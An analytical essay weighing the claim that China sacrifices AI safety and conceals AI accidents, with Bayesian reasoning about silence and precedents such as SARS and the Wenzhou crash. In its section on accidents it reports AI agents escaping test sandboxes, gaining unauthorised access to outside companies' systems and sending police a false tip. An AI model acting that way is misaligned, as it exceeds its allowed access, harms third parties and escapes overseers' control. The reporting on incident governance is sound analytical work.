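# Does China sacrifice AI safety and hide accidents? The claims and how to check them

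## What is claimed, by whom, and what counts as an AI accident

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) and treat each other as rivals for its military and economic benefits. Since 2023, several American analysts have argued that an AI disaster is more likely to come from China. They say China's leaders put speed and technological supremacy ahead of safety, and that the authorities would hide any serious harm an AI system did there. Chinese officials reject the charge, and some researchers who study Chinese regulation dispute much of it. Other critics think Chinese AI may well be dangerous but deny that this excuses American inaction.

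### Chinese developers and their regulators

About ten companies do most of the work that foreigners have in mind when they speak of Chinese AI. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, mapped them by city in Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview. Baidu, ByteDance, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and Zhipu AI work in Beijing, DeepSeek and Alibaba in Hangzhou, Tencent and Huawei in Shenzhen, and MiniMax in Shanghai. Behind them comes a very long tail. Bloomberg Intelligence counts nearly 1,000 large language models in China, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

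Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model and test it. Most American frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time) are closed. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes the Chinese strategy as global adoption of cheaper, open models, though Alibaba has kept the most powerful version of its latest model to itself. Chinese models trail the American frontier by some months. Openness matters to the dispute because outsiders can examine an open model without Beijing's permission, and because nobody, not even the developer, can recall the copies once people have them.

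Several state bodies oversee AI in China. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) sorts them roughly into those that want control and those that want speed. The control camp includes the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of internet and AI services, and the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. The CAC runs the content rules and security assessments, and supervises TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which writes much of the technical guidance on AI. The National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology push for adoption, with a target of more than 90% adoption by 2030 for products such as AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Lee admits that the camps overlap in practice, and all these bodies answer to the same Party leadership.

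The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) causes confusion because it covers both safety, in the sense of preventing accidents, and security, in the sense of preventing attacks and political threats. Lee recounts that when Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published an essay on AI risks in September 2026, the first risk he listed was hostile forces using fake audio and video to wage "public-opinion warfare". The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, found a similar mixture in a set of CAC standards that carry the name of AI safety and encode the Party's information controls. So an official who says that China takes AI *anquan* seriously may be telling the truth, but a foreign listener may learn very little from this about accident prevention. Still, it would be a mistake to dismiss the word altogether, because the CAC's latest governance framework also recognises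 loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

### The argument of Drexel and Kelley

*China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023) is the fullest statement of the accusation. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley wrote it while they were researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They begin with the Cold War, when people feared nuclear war above all, yet the worst nuclear catastrophe happened at Chernobyl, an obscure power station in Ukraine. A flawed reactor design and operators' mistakes caused the disaster, and an authoritarian government bungled the response. Drexel and Kelley think people are overlooking the same kind of risk today. Autonomous weapons get the attention, and few people consider that an engineer could cause a catastrophe by accident, for instance through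 trading systems that crash a market or a cyberattack tool that spreads out of control.

Drexel and Kelley then give their reasons for expecting such an accident in China, starting with attitudes to risk. In an Ipsos survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents believed that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Drexel and Kelley trace the gap to censorship. After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in Ohio in 2023, state legislators began work on new safety rules. In China, they argue, the government suppresses news of disasters to shield itself from criticism, which leads to what they call "disaster amnesia". The public cannot press for change, the government need not learn anything, and business owners who cut corners are seldom held accountable.

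Drexel and Kelley argue that haste adds to the danger. Beijing wants China to be the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and they hold that the challenger in a contest between great powers usually accepts more risk than the incumbent. Their main precedent is the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's rush to industrialise, which ended in famine.

The final step in the argument is that Party officials suppress bad news because reporting it to their superiors puts their positions at risk, so a problem that early action might have contained grows into a crisis. The evidence is a series of past cover-ups, mostly in public health. From the whole argument, Drexel and Kelley conclude that the danger of AI accidents is "most severe in China". In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said more bluntly that Beijing was "sacrificing safety in pursuit of speed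 and supremacy" and taking more care to hide accidents than to avoid them.

The article responds to two objections. China regulates AI more readily than the United States does, but the article argues that much of that legislation serves to keep companies subservient and competitive and to suppress information that threatens the regime. China also lags behind in the most sophisticated and therefore riskiest systems, but the article argues that developers can steal or copy an advanced model and may strip out its safety features when they do. The article concedes that the United States, as the pioneer, runs a high risk of damaging failures of its own, and that China's AI drive had "not yet produced any crises".

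That last concession weakens the case more than its proponents acknowledge. They have no Chinese AI disaster to examine, so they argue by analogy from famine, epidemics and rail crashes, and the analogy holds only if AI companies and their regulators behave as local health officials did. The survey is even weaker evidence, because what the general public hopes for is almost no guide to how carefully an engineer at Alibaba tests a model. Kelley said in the interview that optimism alone does not necessarily make China more dangerous, and pointed to its causes instead. But those causes are open to argument. Tse attributes the optimism to economic growth rather than amnesia, noting that China's output per person has grown more than 140-fold in the lifetimes of Tse's parents, who were born in Fujian province around the 1960s.

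The argument about frightened officials seems to rest on a sounder mechanism, since it doesn't depend on a theory of national mood. But it supports a narrower conclusion, that an accident in China would do more damage before anyone in charge heard of it. It isn't a reason to expect more accidents.

### Who uses the argument, and for what

Drexel has restated the argument at least twice, and his policy advice has changed. In 2023 Drexel and Kelley wanted Washington to restrict the flow of easily weaponised AI research to China, champion global safety standards and monitor advanced laboratories for signs of trouble. In CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), Drexel and Caleb Withers wrote of an "outsized likelihood" of AI catastrophes originating from China, named the censorship of information on accidents as one of the causes, and advised the US government to prepare for disasters abroad. In CNAS's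 *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Drexel, now a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, called China's "deficient safety culture" probably the greatest risk, despite the country's regulations. He therefore advised the United States to extend its lead as far as it can and expect little from agreements, while keeping up some discreet diplomacy on AI safety.

One use of the argument is to support export controls. Drexel told Webster that restrictions on chip sales were a step towards keeping the most dangerous capabilities out of China's reach. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, also wants the controls to stay, for somewhat different reasons. ABC News reported that in a September 2026 essay Amodei called for slower AI development on safety grounds, and argued that the United States should slow China's progress too while seeking its cooperation.

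The other use is to explain why America cannot slow down. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The host of the Cognitive Revolution podcast heard the same premise from technical staff at leading AI developers, some of whom added that "China doesn't care about AI safety". President Donald Trump has claimed that more regulation could let China overtake the United States, and has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins".

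This reasoning does not depend on Drexel and Kelley's claim that China is reckless. It assumes only that China will not stop, which could be true even if China were careful. The two claims appear together because refusing to stop sounds responsible when the rival is reckless. CNAS (2026) also describes the global spread of Chinese frontier models, and the Communist Party's use of them, as a growing threat to American national security, a charge that has little to do with accidents.

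### The replies

Beijing holds that development and security go together. Lee reads the Chen essay as saying that security is the political condition that allows development to continue, so there is nothing to trade off. President Xi Jinping told Trump in September 2026 that "AI must be kept under human control". Some Chinese advisers put more emphasis on development. Gao Wen, a member of the national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that "Development is paramount". The quote comes from *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in the South China Morning Post. Gao wanted regulation that makes AI systems trustworthy, but objected to restrictions that hold the technology back.

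Tse's defence is based on China's rules, which require consumer-facing AI products to pass tests before release and AI-generated content to carry labels. National standards also address catastrophic risks, including loss of control. The podcast's host thought the testing requirement was stronger than anything in American law at the time, but roughly equal to what the leading American companies were already doing. Concordia advises Chinese government bodies and works with Chinese laboratories, so Tse knows the system well and may have some interest in protecting its reputation.

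Kelley had wondered in the interview whether China's support for safety standards was "all for show". *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives decent evidence against a related suspicion, that Chinese scientists voice concern about AI mainly to impress foreigners. Most of the statements the essay collects were in Chinese, many of them from speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences, and nobody had promoted them abroad. This doesn't show that ministries listen to the scientists, and Lee thinks the people who worry about frontier risks have far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, described a significant shift over the previous two years in how China's AI community discusses safety. Part of that shift came after Drexel and Kelley had published, so they could not have taken all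 of it into account.

Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist who covers Asian technology, belongs to neither camp. Thorbecke expects that worrying behaviour from Chinese AI agents is "likely only a matter of time", since competition among the country's many developers is fierce and the industry is putting far more money into agents. But Thorbecke also argued in October 2026 that China already has burdensome AI regulations and that "using it as the boogeyman is no longer a convincing excuse for inaction" by lawmakers in Washington. The same column quotes Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, who wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that Americans were debating, and suggested that developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel them. The quotation supports Drexel and Kelley's case, but Thorbecke cites it as a sign of how unhelpful the global debate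 has become.

There is also an argument from self-interest. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that a Party obsessed with control has little reason to let autonomous machines run wild. Lily Kuo, in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), imagines Beijing responding to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible. This is a fair reply to the charge of recklessness, but it doesn't answer the charge of concealment. It may even strengthen that charge, because a developer who expects to be arrested has a strong reason to keep quiet.

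Finally, Beijing counters that American safety warnings are a way to hold China back. After Amodei's essay, the Foreign Ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) then accused the American companies of protecting their market dominance, and noted that the same firms were still adding computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares. A scholar at Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues more subtly that countries now compete over how to define AI risk, so warnings fail to produce cooperation.

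The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei's plan for a slowdown openly included slowing China. But the warnings should still be judged on their merits, since a company can gain from a real danger. China is also not alone in opposing a slowdown. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too.

### What counts as an accident

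From here on, "AI accident" means an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, or takes a dangerous action nobody intended, in testing, internal use or deployment. The definition excludes deliberate misuse, which Drexel and Kelley do not always distinguish from accidents. One of their warning signs is a team of drug researchers who used AI to design 40,000 potential biochemical weapons in under six hours. The result was alarming, but the researchers had given the system that task. The stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading briefly wiped out a trillion dollars, fits the definition much better.

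Accidents can happen in very different settings:

- In July 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke out of the environment in which the laboratory was evaluating it and got into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, as Thorbecke recounts.
- Robotaxis in the city of Wuhan, part of the public transport there, suffered a mass failure. Regulators reportedly responded by suspending new licences for autonomous vehicles nationwide, according to The Korea Times' *China's biggest weakness on AI* (2026).
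- A Xiaomi SU7 car crashed, with fatal injuries, seconds after the driver took over from its assisted-driving system. The incident monitor that carries OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025) lists the crash as an AI incident, though its entries do not represent the organisation's official views.
- For weapons the example is hypothetical. Drexel suggested to Webster a system that mistakes a school for a bunker.

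The car crash shows how much attribution can matter. A human held the wheel at the moment of impact, and a manufacturer could argue that the driver was at fault. The monitor counts the crash because the system had been in use until seconds before and people were harmed. A risky practice that has not led to an event falls outside the definition. Chinese carmakers now use AI to cut the development of a new model to as little as 18 months, and the OECD's *AI-Driven Rapid Car Development in China Triggers Regulatory Safety Concerns* (2026) treats the shorter testing as a plausible hazard.

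An accident also does not require a frontier model. *AI Accidents*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warned that machine-learning models from 2020 could still be running decades later, much as old software still runs stock exchanges. A country some months behind the frontier therefore has plenty of systems that can fail.

A near miss is an unintended, dangerous action that happens to cause no harm. The American firm Frontier Security, cited by Thorbecke, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, during cybersecurity testing. No harm is on record, so this looks like a near miss. Developers can learn from near misses without anyone being harmed, but these events are also the easiest to keep quiet, because no victim will complain.

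Concealment means knowingly withholding information about an accident from a regulator, a customer or another party entitled to it. Suppose that a model at a Chinese company copies itself out of a test environment. If nobody notices, the company has a monitoring problem but has not concealed anything. If its engineers notice and repair the fault, and no law or contract obliges them to tell anyone, keeping it to themselves is not concealment either. Lee notes that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks and does not publish the results. Unless someone is entitled to those results, withholding them is ordinary commercial secrecy, which American companies also practise.

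## How to turn the accusation into statements that evidence can test

The charge that China is reckless with AI and hides the results combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. A government could put speed first while its companies test carefully, because faulty products lose customers. A careful company could have an accident and cover it up. And everything Drexel and Kelley wrote about China could be true even if China is no worse than the United States. So it helps to judge four statements separately.

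| Statement | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese state ranks speed above safety | Officials know of a specific hazard and let a release go ahead to meet a growth target | Officials delay or withdraw a valuable system because it might cause an accident, and accept the cost |
| Chinese developers take fewer precautions than their systems need | A company skips a standard safety test, or releases a model with a dangerous fault that such a test would have caught | A company holds back a model, or removes a capability, after its own tests reveal a danger |
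| Companies or officials conceal accidents | A document or a named witness shows that someone knew of an accident and kept it from a person entitled to hear of it | A company or regulator discloses an accident that no outsider had discovered |
| All this is worse than in the United States | The same measure, applied to both countries, gives a worse result for China | The same measure shows no difference, or a worse result for the United States |

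The statement about the state has to be tested by looking at which hazard officials acted on and when. If the CAC holds up a chatbot because it might criticise the Party, that doesn't show care about accidents, even though officials would use the word *anquan* for both political risks and accidents. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how the leadership rates the country's technology and economy. A strict rule from a confident year is therefore weaker evidence than one that officials keep in force when they think China is falling behind.

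The statement about developers is about what they do, which may differ from what they publish. A company can test its models without publishing the results, as DeepSeek reportedly does. A low disclosure rate (the share of model releases for which a developer publishes safety-test results) is therefore better evidence of how open a developer is than of how careful it is.

To test a claim of concealment, one has to ask who hid what from whom. Drexel and Kelley describe officials hiding bad news from their superiors. If that happened with an AI accident, the leadership in Beijing would be deceived too, and might give a foreign government an honest but useless answer. Central censorship of an accident that the leadership knows about is a different failing, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

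Comparing China with the United States by counting incidents is likely to mislead. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count mixes together how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use causes harm. A country could have the highest count because its newspapers report incidents more thoroughly. The public databases also draw mainly on news stories and favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English, so an accident in the United States is more likely to be recorded than an identical one in China.

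### Three stages before anyone hears of it

Outsiders hear of few Chinese AI accidents. That is reassuring only if accidents there usually become public, which requires someone to notice the accident, someone to report it to managers or a regulator, and someone to publish it. Mengesha and colleagues divide this process into six filters between a harm and its entry in a database, and warn that the biases from these filters multiply.

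Even well-equipped developers can fail to notice accidents. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs of its own Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic reached at first had not detected anything either, so for about three months all sides could have stayed silent without hiding anything. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that the first scan also missed one of four incidents.

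Automatic monitoring does not close this gap. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of faults in cloud services for generative AI, in which people rather than automated monitors had reported 38.3% of the incidents. The paper also found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries routinely use such systems to detect danger.

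Once someone notices an incident, they still have to report it upward, and people have ordinary reasons not to. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed twenty studies of American workers who did not report their own injuries or illnesses, for reasons unrelated to fear of the Party. Often there may also be no proper channel for reporting. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a study led jointly by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. It found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

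Reporting an incident to the authorities does not guarantee that it becomes public. Mengesha and colleagues note that California's law on frontier developers requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state, but not to the public. Publication can also come late. On 18 July 2026, a Claude model that Anthropic had set to perform sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The public learned of it in October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it. An observer who found no public report in August would have been wrong to conclude that no incident had occurred.

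Even in open societies, official records miss some deaths. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of Norwegian registers, cites a comparison with coroners' records in Australia, which found that official safety bodies and compensation agencies had missed a third of deaths from work injuries between 1989 and 1992. Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between two independent lists to estimate how many cases both missed.

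Suppose, using invented numbers, that people notice 60% of AI accidents and report half of those upward, and that a fifth of the reported accidents reach the public. The public would then learn of only 6% of all accidents (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06).

Suppose that out of 100 accidents, 40 go unnoticed, 30 are known only to the people who noticed them, 24 are reported to managers or officials but not made public, and 6 become public. The public record would then be missing 94 accidents, but nobody could have concealed the 40 that went unnoticed. Whether anyone concealed the other 54 depends on whether someone else was entitled to hear of them. A secretive state could produce this pattern, but so could a fairly honest one with poor monitoring and no duty to publish.

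### What silence should do to one's opinion

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) shows that the popular motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is often false. If there are no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin, that is some evidence that no bear has been there, provided that somebody has looked for tracks and that a visit makes tracks more likely. Stephens then adds a friend in the cabin who always covers up bear tracks. The snow will now be smooth whether or not a bear came, so the lack of tracks is not evidence either way.

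Most real cases lie somewhere between the clean snow and the tidy friend, and a short formula covers the whole range. Let p be the chance, before considering the silence, that an accident happened in some period. Let d be the chance that an accident would have become public if it had happened. Silence can arise in two ways: an accident happened and stayed hidden, which has the chance p(1 − d), or no accident happened, which has the chance 1 − p. The chance that an accident happened although nobody reported one is the first of these divided by their sum:

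p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose p = 0.5, meaning an accident was as likely as not. If d = 0.9, the chance that an accident happened despite the silence is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%, so silence from a country that publishes nearly everything should be very reassuring. If d = 0.2, the result is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44%, so silence has barely changed the odds. If d = 0.06, the figure from the three stages, the result is about 48%. If d = 0, as with the friend who hides every trace, the result is p.

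These inputs are invented to show the reasoning, and nobody has measured p or d for Chinese AI. The formula also leaves out false reports. If these were common, even some accident-free periods would have reports, and silence would be a slightly weaker sign of safety than calculated here.

The value of d depends heavily on the kind of accident. An AI failure that blacked out a province would have millions of witnesses, and its cause probably couldn't stay hidden for long. A model that escaped a test environment for an hour might have no witnesses. The lack of any known AI catastrophe in China therefore seems to be decent evidence that there hasn't been one, but the lack of known near misses is almost no evidence that there haven't been any.

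### How each side can make its case untestable

The formula gives exactly p when d is zero and less than p when d is above zero, so silence can reduce the suspicion of an accident or leave it unchanged, but cannot increase it. An accuser who says "we have heard nothing, so they must be hiding something" is making an old mistake. The essay collection Read the Sequences gives the example of Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States. During the Second World War, Warren argued that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was itself ominous, and said, "I believe we are just being lulled into a false sense of security." The absence of sabotage should have made him less suspicious. A hidden network of saboteurs might well have held back, but people who were not saboteurs were even more likely to commit no sabotage.

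The accusation against China becomes untestable if its supporters take silence as proof of concealment and any accident that China discloses as proof of recklessness, because then no possible news could count against it. As another essay in Read the Sequences puts it, every expectation of evidence has to be balanced by an equal and opposite expectation of counterevidence. If a disclosed accident would raise one's suspicion that accidents happen, the absence of one has to lower that suspicion, at least a little.

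*China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* comes close to this trap. Drexel and Kelley treat suppressed disasters as evidence for their view, but when scandals did become public, as with poisoned infant formula in 2008, they describe the official response as scapegoating and promises of reform with limited effect. They also discount much of China's AI regulation as political control. They may be right in each case, but their argument would be stronger if they had said what Chinese response would have changed their minds.

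The argument from silence is stronger when there are good independent reasons to think that accidents must be happening. Silence can then be evidence of a low d. Suppose the chance of an accident over some period is 0.95, and an observer is unsure whether a country publishes 90% of its accidents or 20%. The chance of complete silence is about 15% if the country publishes 90% and 81% if it publishes 20%, so silence is more than five times as likely at the lower rate. If the chance of an accident is only 0.1, the figures are 91% and 98%, and silence hardly helps the observer tell the two rates apart.

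This is legitimate only if the accuser first establishes from other evidence, such as the record of similar systems elsewhere, that accidents are likely. It would be circular to use the silence to prove secrecy and then the secrecy to prove accidents. A low d might also come from bad monitoring.

Defenders of China can also make their position untestable, by reading silence as proof that the rules work, dismissing foreign reports of accidents as hostile propaganda, and presenting the accidents that Beijing does disclose as proof of vigilance. Silence supports their case only to the extent that an accident would have become public. Defenders who want silence to count therefore have a reason to favour whatever would raise d, including whistleblower protection and duties to publish.

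### Grading the sources

Some claims about Chinese AI come from the people who ran the system, and others from people reasoning about what a one-party state would probably do. For the question of whether a particular accident happened, a rough order from strongest to weakest is:

1. A developer's own paper that admits the accident. The company knows the most and has little to gain from inventing a failure. Its assurance that nothing went wrong deserves much less trust.
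2. A regulator's notice. Regulators can demand records, though they may have failures of their own to play down.
3. An outside test that others can reproduce. This is the best evidence of how a model behaves, and on that question it outranks the developer's word. It cannot show what happened inside the company, or who knew.
4. A named witness, such as a former engineer. Others can check whether the person was in a position to know.
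5. An anonymous report. Where speaking openly could lead to arrest, it may be the only kind of testimony available, but outsiders can check very little of it.
6. An inference from the political system. It can help someone choose values for p and d. It cannot establish that any particular accident took place.

A source keeps its grade however often others repeat it, so ten articles based on one anonymous report count as one anonymous report. Giving no answer should also be acceptable. Mengesha and colleagues grade their estimates by quality of evidence, from direct measurement down to expert judgement. They give no estimate when experts cannot agree or when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude.

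Most of Drexel and Kelley's case is at the bottom of this scale. But an inference from the political system can still be much better than a guess if it rests on a well-documented record of how Chinese companies and officials handled accidents in other industries.

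## What hidden accidents in other Chinese industries show

Drexel and Kelley expect China to cover up an AI accident mainly because Chinese officials have covered up other disasters. Those cover-ups varied more than the accusation suggests, with city officials deceiving the national leadership in some cases and national authorities deceiving the public in others. We can't tell from the famous cases how common false reporting is, but economists have found ways to measure it.

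### SARS, 2002–03

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a viral pneumonia, infected more than 5,300 people in China and killed 349. The earliest known case appeared in the southern province of Guangdong in mid-November 2002. The Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), the record of an American workshop, describes how slowly news of the outbreak spread. On 27 January 2003, a team of experts sent its findings to the provincial health bureau in a report marked "top secret". For three days, nobody authorised to open it was available. The bureau then sent hospitals a bulletin, but most health workers were away for the Chinese New Year. The secrecy marking also stopped Guangdong from discussing the outbreak with other provinces and kept the information from neighbouring Hong Kong.

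Text messages about a "deadly flu" were circulating in the city of Guangzhou by 8 February. Three days later the province held press conferences and announced 305 cases. On 23 February its propaganda bureau stopped the coverage again, after some reporters began to question the official response.

Much of this secrecy was lawful. An infectious disease counted as a state secret until the Ministry of Health announced it, and the new pneumonia was not on the list of diseases that local officials had to report. The ministry had known of the outbreak since January, so at this stage the central government had information that hospitals and the public lacked.

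That changed in March, when the disease reached the capital. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, was about to hold its annual session, and Beijing's city government hid the scale of the outbreak from both the Party leadership and the public. Military hospitals had a separate reporting system and withheld their figures from the health ministry until mid-April. On 2 April the State Council, China's cabinet, declared SARS "under effective control", based on a ministry briefing. The next day the health minister told reporters that Beijing had 12 cases.

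Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at one of the military hospitals, knew this was false and wrote to two television stations, which did nothing. *Time* magazine published his account on 9 April. PBS (2003) reported that Jiang knew of 106 cases in Beijing when the official count was 19, while Fewsmith's *China's Response to SARS* puts his figure at no fewer than 120 in three military hospitals. Experts from the World Health Organization (WHO) then visited the hospitals. The Los Angeles Times' *China Is Faulted on SARS* reported that they called Jiang's allegations "very credible", and that a WHO official estimated 100 to 200 cases in the city when the official count was 37. The visit may have been partly staged, since ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS* recounts that hospital staff told the journalist John Pomfret that SARS patients had been moved out while WHO officials were visiting.

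On 20 April, about seven weeks after Beijing's first case, the government raised the city's count from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the mayor. The state punished Jiang by keeping him under surveillance until his death at 91, according to *Doctor who exposed the size of the 2003 SARS outbreak dies at 91* (Feng, 2023).

### The Wenzhou train collision, 2011

On 23 July 2011, a high-speed train ran into the back of another on a viaduct near the eastern city of Wenzhou, killing 40 people. The crash was too visible to hide, but officials tried to control what people learned about its cause and the rescue. Soon afterward, excavators broke up some of the fallen carriages and buried them nearby. Leaked propaganda directives told reporters to stay away from the scene and not to focus on the burial, according to Index on Censorship.

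The attempt failed within days. Videos of the burial spread online, and tens of millions of users of the microblogging service Weibo posted about the crash. Even some state media ignored the directives. On 28 July a railway research institute admitted that its signalling equipment had a design flaw. The Los Angeles Times' *China pledges open, transparent inquiry of train crash* (2011) reported that Premier Wen Jiabao went to the site the same day and promised an "open and transparent" investigation.

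The public waited five months for the full report, which had been due in September and came out on 28 December. It lacked some technical details, according to Railway Gazette, but it confirmed "serious design flaws" in the signalling and sloppy management. The inquiry held 54 people responsible, including a former railway minister. The investigators were more forgiving about the burial. Xin (2011), in *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'*, reports their explanation that railway officials were following past practice and stopped before burying any vital evidence. A sceptic may doubt this because one part of the government was clearing another.

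Still, the railway ministry recalled the flawed equipment, lowered train speeds and halted construction. Drexel and Kelley's term "disaster amnesia" fits this case poorly. The authorities restricted the news but learned from the accident anyway, perhaps because so many people had seen what happened.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

*Public Health Crises In Comparison* (2021) describes how China improved its health infrastructure and reformed public health governance after SARS, and how the outbreak in Wuhan tested those reforms. One reform was an online system that let hospitals report unusual infections to the national disease-control centre without waiting for local officials.

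The public soon learned that the new disease existed, but the authorities held back how fast it was spreading and that people were infecting one another. Doctors in Wuhan noticed a cluster of odd pneumonia cases in the last week of December 2019, and the city's health commission announced 27 cases on 31 December. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat group. For nearly two weeks in January, the city reported no new cases while the city and then the province held their yearly political meetings.

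The national authorities withheld information too. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by the first days of January, but it became public only on 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released it without official permission. The authorities closed that team's laboratory the next day for "rectification". On 14 January the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS, according to documents later obtained by the Associated Press. The public learned only on 20 January that the virus was passing between people. By then Thailand and Japan had both found cases in travellers from Wuhan, which made the official account of a small, contained outbreak hard to believe.

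So the central government kept a grave warning from the public for at least six days, and the local silence lasted about three weeks. Those weeks mattered because the outbreak was growing exponentially and millions of people were travelling for the New Year. Hiding a rail crash for three weeks does much less harm than hiding something that spreads. Some AI accidents could also spread, for example if an agent copied itself across other people's computers.

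### A submarine at Wuhan, 2024

In September 2024, American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that an attack submarine of China's newest type had sunk beside a pier at a Wuhan shipyard in May or June. Thomas Shugart, a former US submarine officer at CNAS, the think tank where Drexel and Kelley worked, had already noticed in commercial satellite images that floating cranes had gathered around the berth. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it had no information to provide.

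The evidence here is thinner than in the other cases. Anyone can buy the pictures, which show some kind of salvage operation, but the identification of the vessel comes largely from unnamed officials of a rival government. Analysts have disagreed about whether it was nuclear-powered, and it isn't clear whether it had nuclear fuel on board. Whether this was concealment in the sense used here depends on the fuel. Most navies would keep quiet about losing a new vessel, and people outside the chain of command aren't normally entitled to know. But if there was a fuelled reactor in the middle of a city of more than ten million people, the residents had a strong claim to be told.

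### Officials judged on numbers they report themselves

All four cases are famous because somebody hid something. Figures that every province or city had to submit, whether or not there was a scandal, give a better sense of how common false reporting is.

In 2004 the central government gave each province a set of "death ceilings", annual limits on several categories of accidental death. Exceeding a ceiling would hurt officials' chances of promotion. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared the deaths that provinces reported with these ceilings. Accidental deaths depend partly on luck, since a single bus crash can add thirty, so over many provinces and years roughly as many totals should fall just above the ceiling as just below it. Fisman and Wang found that, in every category, the number of reported totals dropped sharply just above the ceiling.

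Such a break is more likely to come from officials leaving out or reclassifying deaths than from greater care, because no safety campaign can control the number of deaths precisely enough to stop at 499. The scheme may still have saved lives. Reported deaths fell further in provinces that also tied city officials' promotions to safety, although false reporting could account for some of that fall. Fisman told the American Economic Association that anyone who gives safety inspectors an incentive should expect them both to improve safety and to manipulate the measure of their performance.

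The second study has a better way to check whether officials reported honestly. Until about 2013, city environmental bureaus collected their own air-quality readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them, so the bureaus could leave out the worst hours or write down lower numbers. The government then automated the stations, which sent readings to Beijing and the public in real time. The instruments for PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) stayed the same. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) uses the exact date of the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. It estimates the trend in reported pollution before and after that date and measures the gap between the two trends on the day itself, a method called regression discontinuity. If the bureaus had reported honestly, there should be no gap,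 because automating the reporting doesn't change the air.

Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which is 35% of the average level after automation. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump. Cities could choose to switch early, perhaps in a clean month that would disguise past cheating, so Greenstone and colleagues also analysed separately the 84 cities that switched on their deadline. The jump in those cities was larger, at 57 micrograms.

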